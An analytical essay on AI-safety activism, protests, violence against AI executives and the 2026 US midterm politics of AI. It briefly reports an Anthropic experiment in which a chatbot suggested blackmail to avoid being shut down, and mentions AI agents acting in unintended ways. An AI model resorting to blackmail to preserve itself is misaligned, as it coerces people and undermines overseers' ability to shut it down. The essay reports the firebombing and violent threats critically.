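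Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century by then. AI safety has no equivalent in the United States, and few voters could probably name a single organisation in the field or explain how PauseAI differs from the Center for AI Safety. People who have never heard of the moderate group cannot come to like it more by comparison with a radical one. The comparison also requires that the two groups seem to belong to the same movement. A Social Change Lab researcher, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), calls resistance to AI "disparate and localized", citing campaigns against facial recognition as one example. An arrest at a data centre protest might therefore neither help nor harm safety researchers. If the same funders back both moderates and radicals, as Leicht worries, opponents could also argue that the difference between them is a pretence.

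Even if voters learned to tell the groups apart, most campaigners would find little encouragement in the experiments. AI safety organisations differ mainly in their aims, which range from voluntary testing to a worldwide halt, and nearly all of them reject violence and property damage. Simpson and colleagues found that a more extreme aim did not help the moderates. On this evidence, a group that calls peacefully for a halt is unlikely to make a testing law look mild by comparison.

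### Opponents, repetition and politicians

Campaigns take place in much less controlled conditions than survey experiments. In the 2024 study of economic statements, participants could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about what they had read. Voters often ignore campaign messages, but they may also hear the same warning many times. Repetition could sustain an effect that otherwise fades within two months, or it could bore people, and a test with one exposure cannot show which.

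Voters also hear arguments against AI safety rules. Engagious tested a script in favour of rapid AI development and found that participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. But it tested this script separately, and because it was looking for a good argument for safety rules, it may not have written the best case against them. The industry can afford to test its messages and is unlikely to use the ones that fail. A more realistic experiment would show people a warning and then a rebuttal from a politician they trust. Conservatives who were horrified by the Hugging Face story might feel differently after hearing President Trump call it a stunt.

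Surveys cannot capture how politicians will respond to a successful message. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early bipartisan support for AI laws partly to the absence of settled party cues, and a popular warning gives politicians a reason to provide those cues. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research that found Americans' party already predicted their views on regulating technology, and concluded that ambitious politicians could exploit the divisions. A message that persuades Democrats and Republicans equally in an experiment can therefore still divide them a year later, if one party adopts it and the other opposes it.

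## Outreach campaigns, protest and violence

For most of the ten years after ChristianKl's comment about Greenpeace, MIRI and its allies largely avoided the general public, so there was little chance to see whether the fear was justified. Since 2023 they have campaigned openly. Small groups have begun to protest outside AI companies, and a much larger movement has formed against data centres.

### An essay, a book and paid videos

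In March 2023 TIME published an essay by Yudkowsky, who wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected "every single member of the human species" to die soon afterwards. He wanted governments to halt large training runs everywhere, and to be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if it broke the ban. Some critics read this as incitement. Yudkowsky answered that he meant states enforcing a treaty, and that violence by individuals would not work. The essay also persuaded some readers. According to Transformer, John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video production and knew nothing about AI, came across it and became a full-time campaigner.

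The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the same case in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Online videos have probably reached more people. The table gives viewing figures from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

| Video | Views |
|---|---|
| Everything on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 | just over 8,000 |
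| One YouTube collaboration that ControlAI paid for | 1.6 million |
| An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored | 1.8 million |
| The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary | 5.8 million |
| A video about an Anthropic experiment, on the channel Species | 10 million |

One paid video brought ControlAI, a British campaign group, about 200 times the audience of its whole channel. Other organisations have copied the method. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make videos and similar material, and mentions a budget of $100,000 a month on its application form. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of what they made in that time concerned AI's effects on society.

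People who watch these videos aren't necessarily persuaded, and many of the videos say little about extinction. Hank Green, the host who took ControlAI's sponsorship for SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The Species video is closer to what ChristianKl feared. It described an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it did poorly until its maker, Drew Spartz, replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". Spartz had found a basis for the new word deep in Anthropic's paper, but a computer science student who knows the paper might well think less of the next warning.

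### Protests outside AI companies

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, holds lawful demonstrations and meets members of Congress. Elmore has said that turnout at its protests is low because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

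Elmore expelled two members, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who wanted to use civil disobedience, and in 2024 they started Stop AI. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in 2025 a few other people fasted in the San Francisco area, Britain and India. Kirchner allegedly assaulted a colleague during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence, and then disappeared. In November 2025, after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged threat from activist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a statement in which Stop AI says it alerted security staff at the major AI companies. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

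Soares and Elmore spoke at the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. The marchers asked the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if every other company did the same. AI-generated pictures of the event falsely showed a dense crowd around a banner about saving jobs, which is roughly the protest one would expect if the public had taken up the cause and changed it.

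### The opposition to data centres

Residents who object to data centres are far more numerous. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites the firm Data Center Watch, which counted hundreds of local opposition groups active in 42 American states by the end of 2025. They complain about water pollution, electricity bills, noise and the small number of permanent jobs. Accounts from districts with a data centre lead people elsewhere to organise before one arrives. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) describes similar disputes from Ireland to Mexico, and Malaysia had its first protest at a data centre construction site in February 2026.

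Activity in the United States rose sharply in the second half of 2025, more likely because of data centre construction than because of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which was published in the same period. Companies were building data centres or had approval to build them in most states, and people can object to the noise of cooling fans without having a view on superintelligence.

The two movements have little in common at the grassroots. A local group can claim victory if the developer builds in the next county, but that does not delay a dangerous model. Safety advocates often think the complaints about water are exaggerated, and Minh Nguyen, the former climate activist, gave water use as an example of a subject on which the two sides cannot agree. Known grants from safety donors have gone to researchers, campaigners and video makers, and there is no sign that these donors fund the residents'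 groups.

There is more contact among leaders. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders, who has taken up popular anger at AI companies. The Future of Life Institute collected signatures for a declaration on AI policy from Sanders, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and from labour unions. Sherman wants to go much further and "run full speed ahead" towards parents and opponents of data centres. Explaining the risk widely therefore brought advocates into contact with people who distrust AI for other reasons, but largely because some advocates went looking for allies. ChristianKl had expected the association to come from recruits who misunderstood the argument.

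### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set a gate on fire but hurt nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where security staff said he had threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) sets out the FBI's case in a sworn statement. Police took a three-part document from the suspect, who appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. The first part says that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and lists names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. It also says that if he was going to call on others to kill, "then I must lead by example". The second part discusses "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman in case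 he survived. These are allegations made to obtain an arrest warrant, so the statement leaves out whatever did not serve that purpose.

The suspect's contact with campaigners is better documented, because the groups involved have confirmed it. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. One message, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes another phrase of his, "a race to the grave". He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On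 Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. A blog in his name discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

His lawyers describe a mental health crisis. According to Courthouse News, he faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and the judge who refused bail accepted that he might be seriously ill but thought him a danger to the public. He pleaded not guilty in May, and federal prosecutors are pursuing a separate case. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, to find out whether he had help. On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but according to Rodríguez (2026), in *Man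 accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*, the defence was not pursuing this for now. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, where prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial.

PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally" and banned the suspect from its server. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). But Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*, found X users who called the attack justified, and one who ranked the suspect alongside Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Transformer found people joking about the attack on Instagram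 under their full names.

Nobody knows how common such views were, since journalists tend to quote the most shocking posts. But the posts suggest that sympathy for the attack had little to do with fear of extinction from AI. People who cheer for attacks on rich executives in general did not get that attitude from LessWrong. Mangione's alleged victim was a health insurance executive, and an Emerson College poll soon after that killing found that 41 per cent of voters under 30 considered it at least somewhat acceptable.

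Safety organisations had already had trouble with their own spokesmen. John Sherman lost his job at the Center for AI Safety over remarks he made on a podcast. According to Transformer, he told listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". The Center said that such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said that he regretted the wording and had meant only that people who learned of the danger would reasonably want to shut the work down. He now runs two other organisations that warn the public about AI, so opponents can still quote him as a voice of the movement.

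### Two explanations

Some critics blame warnings about AI risk for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can be "radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric" even if nobody calls for violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that putting some of these ideas into the world has consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", but softened his objection after reading Lehane's remarks in full. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people should base what they say about AI on facts, not fear.

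Abrams's advice is sensible for anyone who exaggerates. It is less helpful to someone who has studied the question and believes that AI will probably kill everyone, because an honest statement of that belief is frightening. They can still say clearly, as Yudkowsky did, that violence is wrong and would not stop the technology.

The other explanation puts more of the blame on the industry. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported in July that talk of AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. The experts included Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada. Scholars of political violence have long argued that a grievance is more dangerous when people think they have no lawful way to address it. An executive who predicts that AI will abolish half of all office jobs and that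 nobody can stop it gives people both a grievance and a reason to feel hopeless.

These explanations are compatible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, has a conditional title, and the book urges governments to stop anyone from building it. A reader who believes both this warning and the companies' claim that nothing will stop them has more reason to despair than a reader who believes only one of these. The phrase "a race to the grave" would fit such a reader's view.

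Other factors may also have influenced the suspect. In acute psychosis, what a person fears may be partly accidental. Lubrano (2026) notes in *A Silent Escalation* that Mangione's example reportedly inspired the suspect, who had talked about "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast exchange. With at least four possible influences on one man, we can't tell how much each contributed.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, studies anti-technology extremism, by which he means movements that ultimately aim to eradicate technology. They see technology as a single machine that reduces people to cogs. Lubrano traces their violence back decades before anyone campaigned about superintelligence, and most of the recent cases he lists have no obvious connection with it. In early 2026 a group that had sabotaged Tesla cut power to thousands of people in Berlin. In April an anarchist cell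 allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near arms factories in France, and police in Rome detained a man suspected of planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 bullets at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

Moreno-Gama does not clearly belong in this category. The writings the FBI describes oppose AI and the people who build it, but do not call for an end to technology in general. Most people who fear extinction from AI fit Lubrano's definition even less, since many would like more nuclear power and faster medical research.

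### Illustration: what a single attack can show

In the three years or so before Yudkowsky's TIME essay, there were apparently no attacks on AI companies or their staff by people who had written about extinction. In the three years after it, there was one. This is weak evidence that the burst of publicity made attacks more likely, because even if it had no effect, a single attack had an even chance of falling in the second period.

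One case also reveals very little about how often to expect another. If attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate, the expected number in three years, λ, has a 95 per cent range whose ends come from

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 0.025, and

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 5.6.

The true rate could therefore be anything from one attack in about 120 years to nearly two a year.

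Five attacks in the second period and none in the first would be harder to dismiss, because chance alone would produce that split only once in 32 times. Even that would not show that the warnings caused the attacks. ChatGPT appeared four months before the TIME essay, and the following years brought much more capable AI, worries about jobs and a boom in data centres. Better evidence would require a list of attacks and threats over many years, with what is known about each attacker's motives. Lubrano says that no comprehensive global database exists and that existing databases often misclassify the attacks. They have frequently listed even Kaczynski as an environmentalist.

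### The record of climate activism

Climate campaigners have been saying that an industry is endangering civilisation for far longer than AI campaigners have, and to a far larger audience. Transformer gives no count of threats or attacks to support its point about the safety of oil executives, but others have also remarked on how little violence there has been. The novelist John Lanchester wrote in 2007 that he found it strange that climate activists had committed no terrorism, and in 2021 Andreas Malm, a Swedish academic who favours sabotage, spent much of a book asking why the movement had remained so peaceful.

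Some radical environmentalists have attacked property. The Earth Liberation Front, a loose network, burned buildings and vehicles in the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, mostly over forests and urban sprawl. Two women damaged an American oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017 to keep oil in the ground. But attacks on individuals have been extremely rare, even though many millions of people believe that climate change threatens their future. This is strong evidence against the idea that belief in a coming catastrophe is enough to make people violent.

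The comparison with climate change is less reassuring about the rare individual who might turn violent. Climate scientists mostly describe harm that builds up over decades and comes from thousands of companies and billions of customers. Warnings about AI often concern the next few years and perhaps five companies, whose heads are famous. A disturbed person could more easily imagine that one attack would make a difference, although the other companies and the victim's colleagues would carry on.

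### "Anti-tech extremism"

American security agencies have begun to treat hostility to technology as a threat. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) describes internal documents, obtained by *Wired*, in which the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centres warn of unrest and violence against the technology industry. One New York police intelligence report predicted that AI could lead to large protests that turn into civil unrest.

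Jacobin, a socialist magazine, objects that the term lumps together worries about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power as one obstacle to progress. ITIF's Luddite Awards grouped worries in much the same way in 2015, but ITIF is a think tank and has no power to put people under surveillance. Specialists in extremism mostly share the concern about lumping people together. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* accepts that the attacks in San Francisco and Indianapolis do not by themselves show that there is a unified movement. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that PauseAI and Stop AI reflect genuine public concern. It distinguishes them even from Anti-Tech Revolution, a group that wants to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means.

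Lubrano warns that treating lawful critics as a security problem would strengthen the most radical among them by confirming that nobody in power will listen. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026) recommends that officials watch only for signs of violent intent and otherwise respond to the public's complaints. Officers who follow this advice would have to decide whether a message such as "it's time to actually act" shows violent intent, when thousands of peaceful campaigners might write the same thing.

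## AI risk in American party politics

Before 2023 neither American party had a recognisable position on AI existential risk. Three years later a Republican president had dismissed fears of AI as a hoax, and Michigan had elected a Democratic senator who wanted to ban superintelligent AI. Campaigners who appealed to the public may have made the subject partisan, but so may experts who lobbied officials in private, or companies that fought regulation. The roles of these groups varied between the main disputes of those years, so the disputes offer some evidence about which groups were responsible.

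### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Executive orders instruct federal agencies and need no vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel them. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the order required companies to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It gave nobody the power to stop a model's release. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, including discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI.

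Transformer counts the order among the achievements of safety advocates' "inside game" with officials. But Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel it, Republicans complained in their 2024 platform that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Some safety advocates think that their colleagues took technical proposals to the people in power, who happened to be Democrats, and that even partial success led Republicans to oppose something on which they had previously had no view. If they are right, working with officials rather than the public did not keep advocates out of party politics.

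Public attention to AI, as well as quiet work, led to the order. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, an open letter had called for a pause seven months before the order, and in May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Republicans also had reasons to dislike the order that had little to do with safety tests. The phrase about left-wing ideas in their platform fits the order's sections on discrimination much better than its reporting rule.

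Investors also wanted the order gone. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) recalls how Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz explained their decision to support Trump in July 2024. They complained about Biden's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust. They also complained that Biden would not see them, though they had met his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. Techdirt, a blog hostile to both men, considers this the most telling part of their explanation. Trump had made his promise seven months before they endorsed him, so the opposition already existed, but they gave it money and a respectable economic argument.

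Republicans probably did not object to the substance for long. In 2025, a lobbyist who took AI safety bills to both parties found that Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the administration's position. The administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute but kept it testing advanced models for threats to national security. In June 2026 it went further than Biden had. Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An analysis published that October in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

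A party can turn against an AI safety measure without a mass campaign to provoke it. But Republicans rejected Biden's executive order on AI more firmly than they rejected government control of powerful models. If advocates made a mistake, it was accepting a policy with no Republican sponsor. Their choice was understandable, because few of them expected Congress to pass anything and some thought time was short.

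### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. AI companies and investors disliked having different rules in different states, and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, championed their position. He rewrote the clause as a condition on federal money for broadband so that it would fit the Senate's budget procedure.

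Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was the most important opponent. Her state is home to much of the country-music industry and had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for artists and children, but withdrew her support a day later. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, urged the audience of his daily programme to fight the clause, and 17 Republican governors signed a letter against it. On 1 July the Senate voted by 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting to keep it.

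The margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the compromise had collapsed, senators who had supported the clause had little reason to defend it on the record. Cruz himself voted with the majority. The result therefore doesn't show how many Republicans would have accepted the moratorium in a closer vote. But Republicans led the revolt, defying their own president's allies.

Few of these opponents talked about extinction. Blackburn wanted to protect musicians and children, the governors wanted to keep their states' powers, and Bannon distrusted rich technology executives. Safety organisations also lobbied against the moratorium, but they were a small part of a coalition that would have formed without them. The industry was pushing for an unpopular measure, which split the Republican Party while Democrats were united against it. If public concern had been turning AI into a contest between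 the parties, one would have expected Republicans to unite behind it.

Republican leaders tried again late in 2025, but failed to add a similar ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Republicans in state government who opposed these efforts were now opposing the president's official policy.

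### Populists and super PACs

In February 2026, Bernie Sanders, the best-known politician on the American left, met Yudkowsky and Soares and heard their argument that AI threatens human extinction. The meeting should not be blamed for giving the issue a left-wing image, because Sanders had already taken a side. He had called for a national halt to building data centres two months earlier, and had been attacking the wealth of technology executives for years.

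Some Republicans also criticised the AI industry. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to government testing. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls these Republican critics "MAGA populists" and distinguishes them from five other groups: the tech right, AI safety, AI ethics, AI populists and pragmatists. MAGA populists had voters and some well-known politicians but no political spending committees of their own in 2026, so both the industry and safety advocates courted their candidates.

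Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry's super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promoted them. The table shows the main groups and their November results, based on Gage's account.

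| Group | Main backers | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million | One national law that overrides state laws | Lost a Senate race and two House races that it had singled out; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its non-profit arm | Binding rules for advanced AI, with support in both parties | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
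| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and education unions | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaigners and donors | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | All six candidates it opposed lost |

By 6 November the tech right had spent $27.9 million on candidates, and the safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million. A different count, quoted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), puts all spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. Either way, the fear that the industry would outspend everyone did not come true. Leading the Future had spoken of $140 million, but it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and had received no new donations in the previous quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future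 stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who, Hashim and Irwin note, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The industry had defeated Bores but had not weakened the position it disliked. By the end of October, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described super PACs that had changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

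### What Democrats campaigned on

Democratic candidates took up AI as a campaign issue during 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about AI or "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor. Democrats and their allies had spent perhaps $60 million on these advertisements. From 2020 to 2024, it found only two advertisements by Democrats and their allies that mentioned large technology companies. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and openly wanted Democrats to win with this message. It argues that more than 130 campaigns would not have reached the same conclusion without careful testing. Some probably did test the message carefully, but campaigns in one party share pollsters and consultants, so their decisions were far from independent.

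Most of the advertisements linked technology companies to corruption or the cost of living. They attacked one Nebraska senator over tax breaks for Meta and an Arizona congressman over benefits for data centres. Others were about children, or about AI systems that deny people health care. Only some warned of dangers from AI itself. The industry had made itself a likely target for Trump's opponents by giving large sums to his inauguration and paying much of the cost of a White House ballroom. The House Republicans' 2025 budget had also given technology companies tax breaks while cutting health benefits.

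At least one prominent candidate campaigned on existential risk. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve themselves, and described the matter as "the existential crisis of our time". His opponent, Mike Rogers, lost despite receiving about $1 million of support from a pro-AI group. El-Sayed had probably listened to safety researchers, at least indirectly. But he is on the left of his party, so Republican voters in Michigan heard about superintelligence from someone most of them already opposed, much as they had heard about the climate from Al Gore.

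### The midterm results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, by the Associated Press's count, including their first Senate win in Kansas since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the result partly to anger over data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had spent several million dollars supporting Graham. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

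The effect of AI is hard to separate from that of everything else that hurt Republicans. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the journalist Casey Newton, lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption before AI. All 11 of the populist groups' targets lost, but both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the list contains only ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80 per cent chance of losing in such a year whatever the groups did, all nine would lose about one time in seven (0.8^9 = 0.13). The true figure would be higher, because a national swing affects many close seats at once.

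Public First provides a better test, because it supported candidates in both parties. The Democrats it supported won, and most of the Republicans lost. The same swing explains these results too, so they do not show that Republican voters punish candidates for taking safety money. The safety and industry networks did not divide strictly along party lines. In one Florida House race, the safety network supported the Republican, Scott Singer, and the industry network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Safety money also went to Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator from Nebraska whom Democrats attacked over tax breaks for Meta.

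The $250 million cited in some accounts of the election is the total that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent on winners and losers, and most of it came from cryptocurrency. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side these super PACs favoured had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) attributes about $170 million of the total to cryptocurrency, including $64 million spent against Sherrod Brown, who still beat Husted in Ohio. Cryptocurrency committees reported winning 92 per cent of their races, but most of those were safe seats. AI groups also supported safe candidates, so their overall win rates are suspect for the same reason.

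California is an exception to the industry's retreat. *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that new super PACs with technology money spent tens of millions of dollars helping moderate Democrats against more progressive opponents in state legislative races, and that almost all their candidates won. California has already passed laws on advanced AI, so these legislators could affect AI policy more than a new member of Congress could. Democrats have gained from anger at AI companies, but those companies' investors helped elect a wing of the party, which complicates any claim that Democrats have become the party of AI safety.

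### September 2026

Public attention to AI risk peaked during a week in early September, two months before the election. Over the first weekend of the month, OpenAI published several posts expressing worry about its own technology. A day or two later Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching the first and largest stage of training AI models. His post had 159 million views by 10 September, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it was far smaller, but newspapers and broadcasters covered the subject for weeks.

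Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Musk also endorsed finding ways to control the speed of development. More than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had supported the same idea in July. These were roughly the messengers ChristianKl had asked for in 2013, since a computer science student who disagreed with Coxon or Amodei would have little reason to think they had never trained a model.

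The subject entered party politics despite their credentials. On 14 September Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House shared a post from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Until then, Republican voters had received mixed signals from Hawley, Bannon, Cruz and the president. Posts like these are close to textbook examples of party cues.

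Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who else was spreading the case against AI safety advocates. His article, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, appeared in Model Republic, a newsletter about the politics of AI. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, and picked out dozens of accounts that promoted this case. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do), and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. He then charted how often the accounts used each line each day.

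Each line of argument became much more common just after Coxon's resignation, though versions of them had long existed. Eleven months earlier, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) had reported that David Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, were separately suggesting that some advocates served themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. In September 2026 the busiest accounts included those of Leading the Future and other political groups with industry connections, Andreessen and Horowitz's firm a16z, a podcast with ties to the White House, and the White House itself. Others belonged to commentators with no known link to the industry. A few of these commentators were on the left and thought that talk of danger was the companies' own advertising.

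Johnston shows convincingly that people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation took a large part in the backlash. It is less clear whether they organised it. He chose accounts because they were spreading the message, so his sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all criticism came from the industry. His charts also lack a comparison with other posts. If all tweets about AI safety rose tenfold that week, a tenfold rise in attacks would mean only that attacks grew in line with the wider discussion. Allies who read the same news and one another's posts will also use similar phrases at similar times without being told to. Evidence of payments or shared drafts would settle whether the backlash was organised, but tweets alone rarely provide it.

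The analysis also cannot show that the campaign changed minds. Johnston thinks that "in many ways, this effort is working", and cites the White House's participation. But the White House was one of the accounts that made the argument, and conservatives' concern about extinction was about the same that month as in 2023.

Johnston has a side in this argument, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. He acknowledges that safety groups are well funded and also deserve scrutiny, but he did not apply the same method to them. A critic who searched safety organisations' posts from the same weeks would very probably find a network of connected accounts repeating a few themes. Johnston had made a similar argument in January, when more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill to keep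 advanced AI chips from China. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspicious similarities between their posts. That bill came from a Republican and had nothing to do with a mass movement, so if he is correct, industry opposition was dividing the right over AI well before Coxon resigned.

Some conservatives dissented from what Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, described as a developing right-wing consensus that "AI doomerism" was foolish or worse. Writing in *The American Conservative*, Day agreed with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein about AI, although he found Klein off-putting and joked that the view was suspect because Klein's ideas tended to end in sanctimony and riots. Day was persuaded because AI agents had already behaved in unintended ways, above all in the Hugging Face incident. The magazine's executive director disagreed with him,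 while another senior editor took his side. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, likewise described a range of competing voices nationally, where others saw two camps.

### The accord and Trump's later statements

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. An executive order of the same day directed agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?*. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by the end of January.

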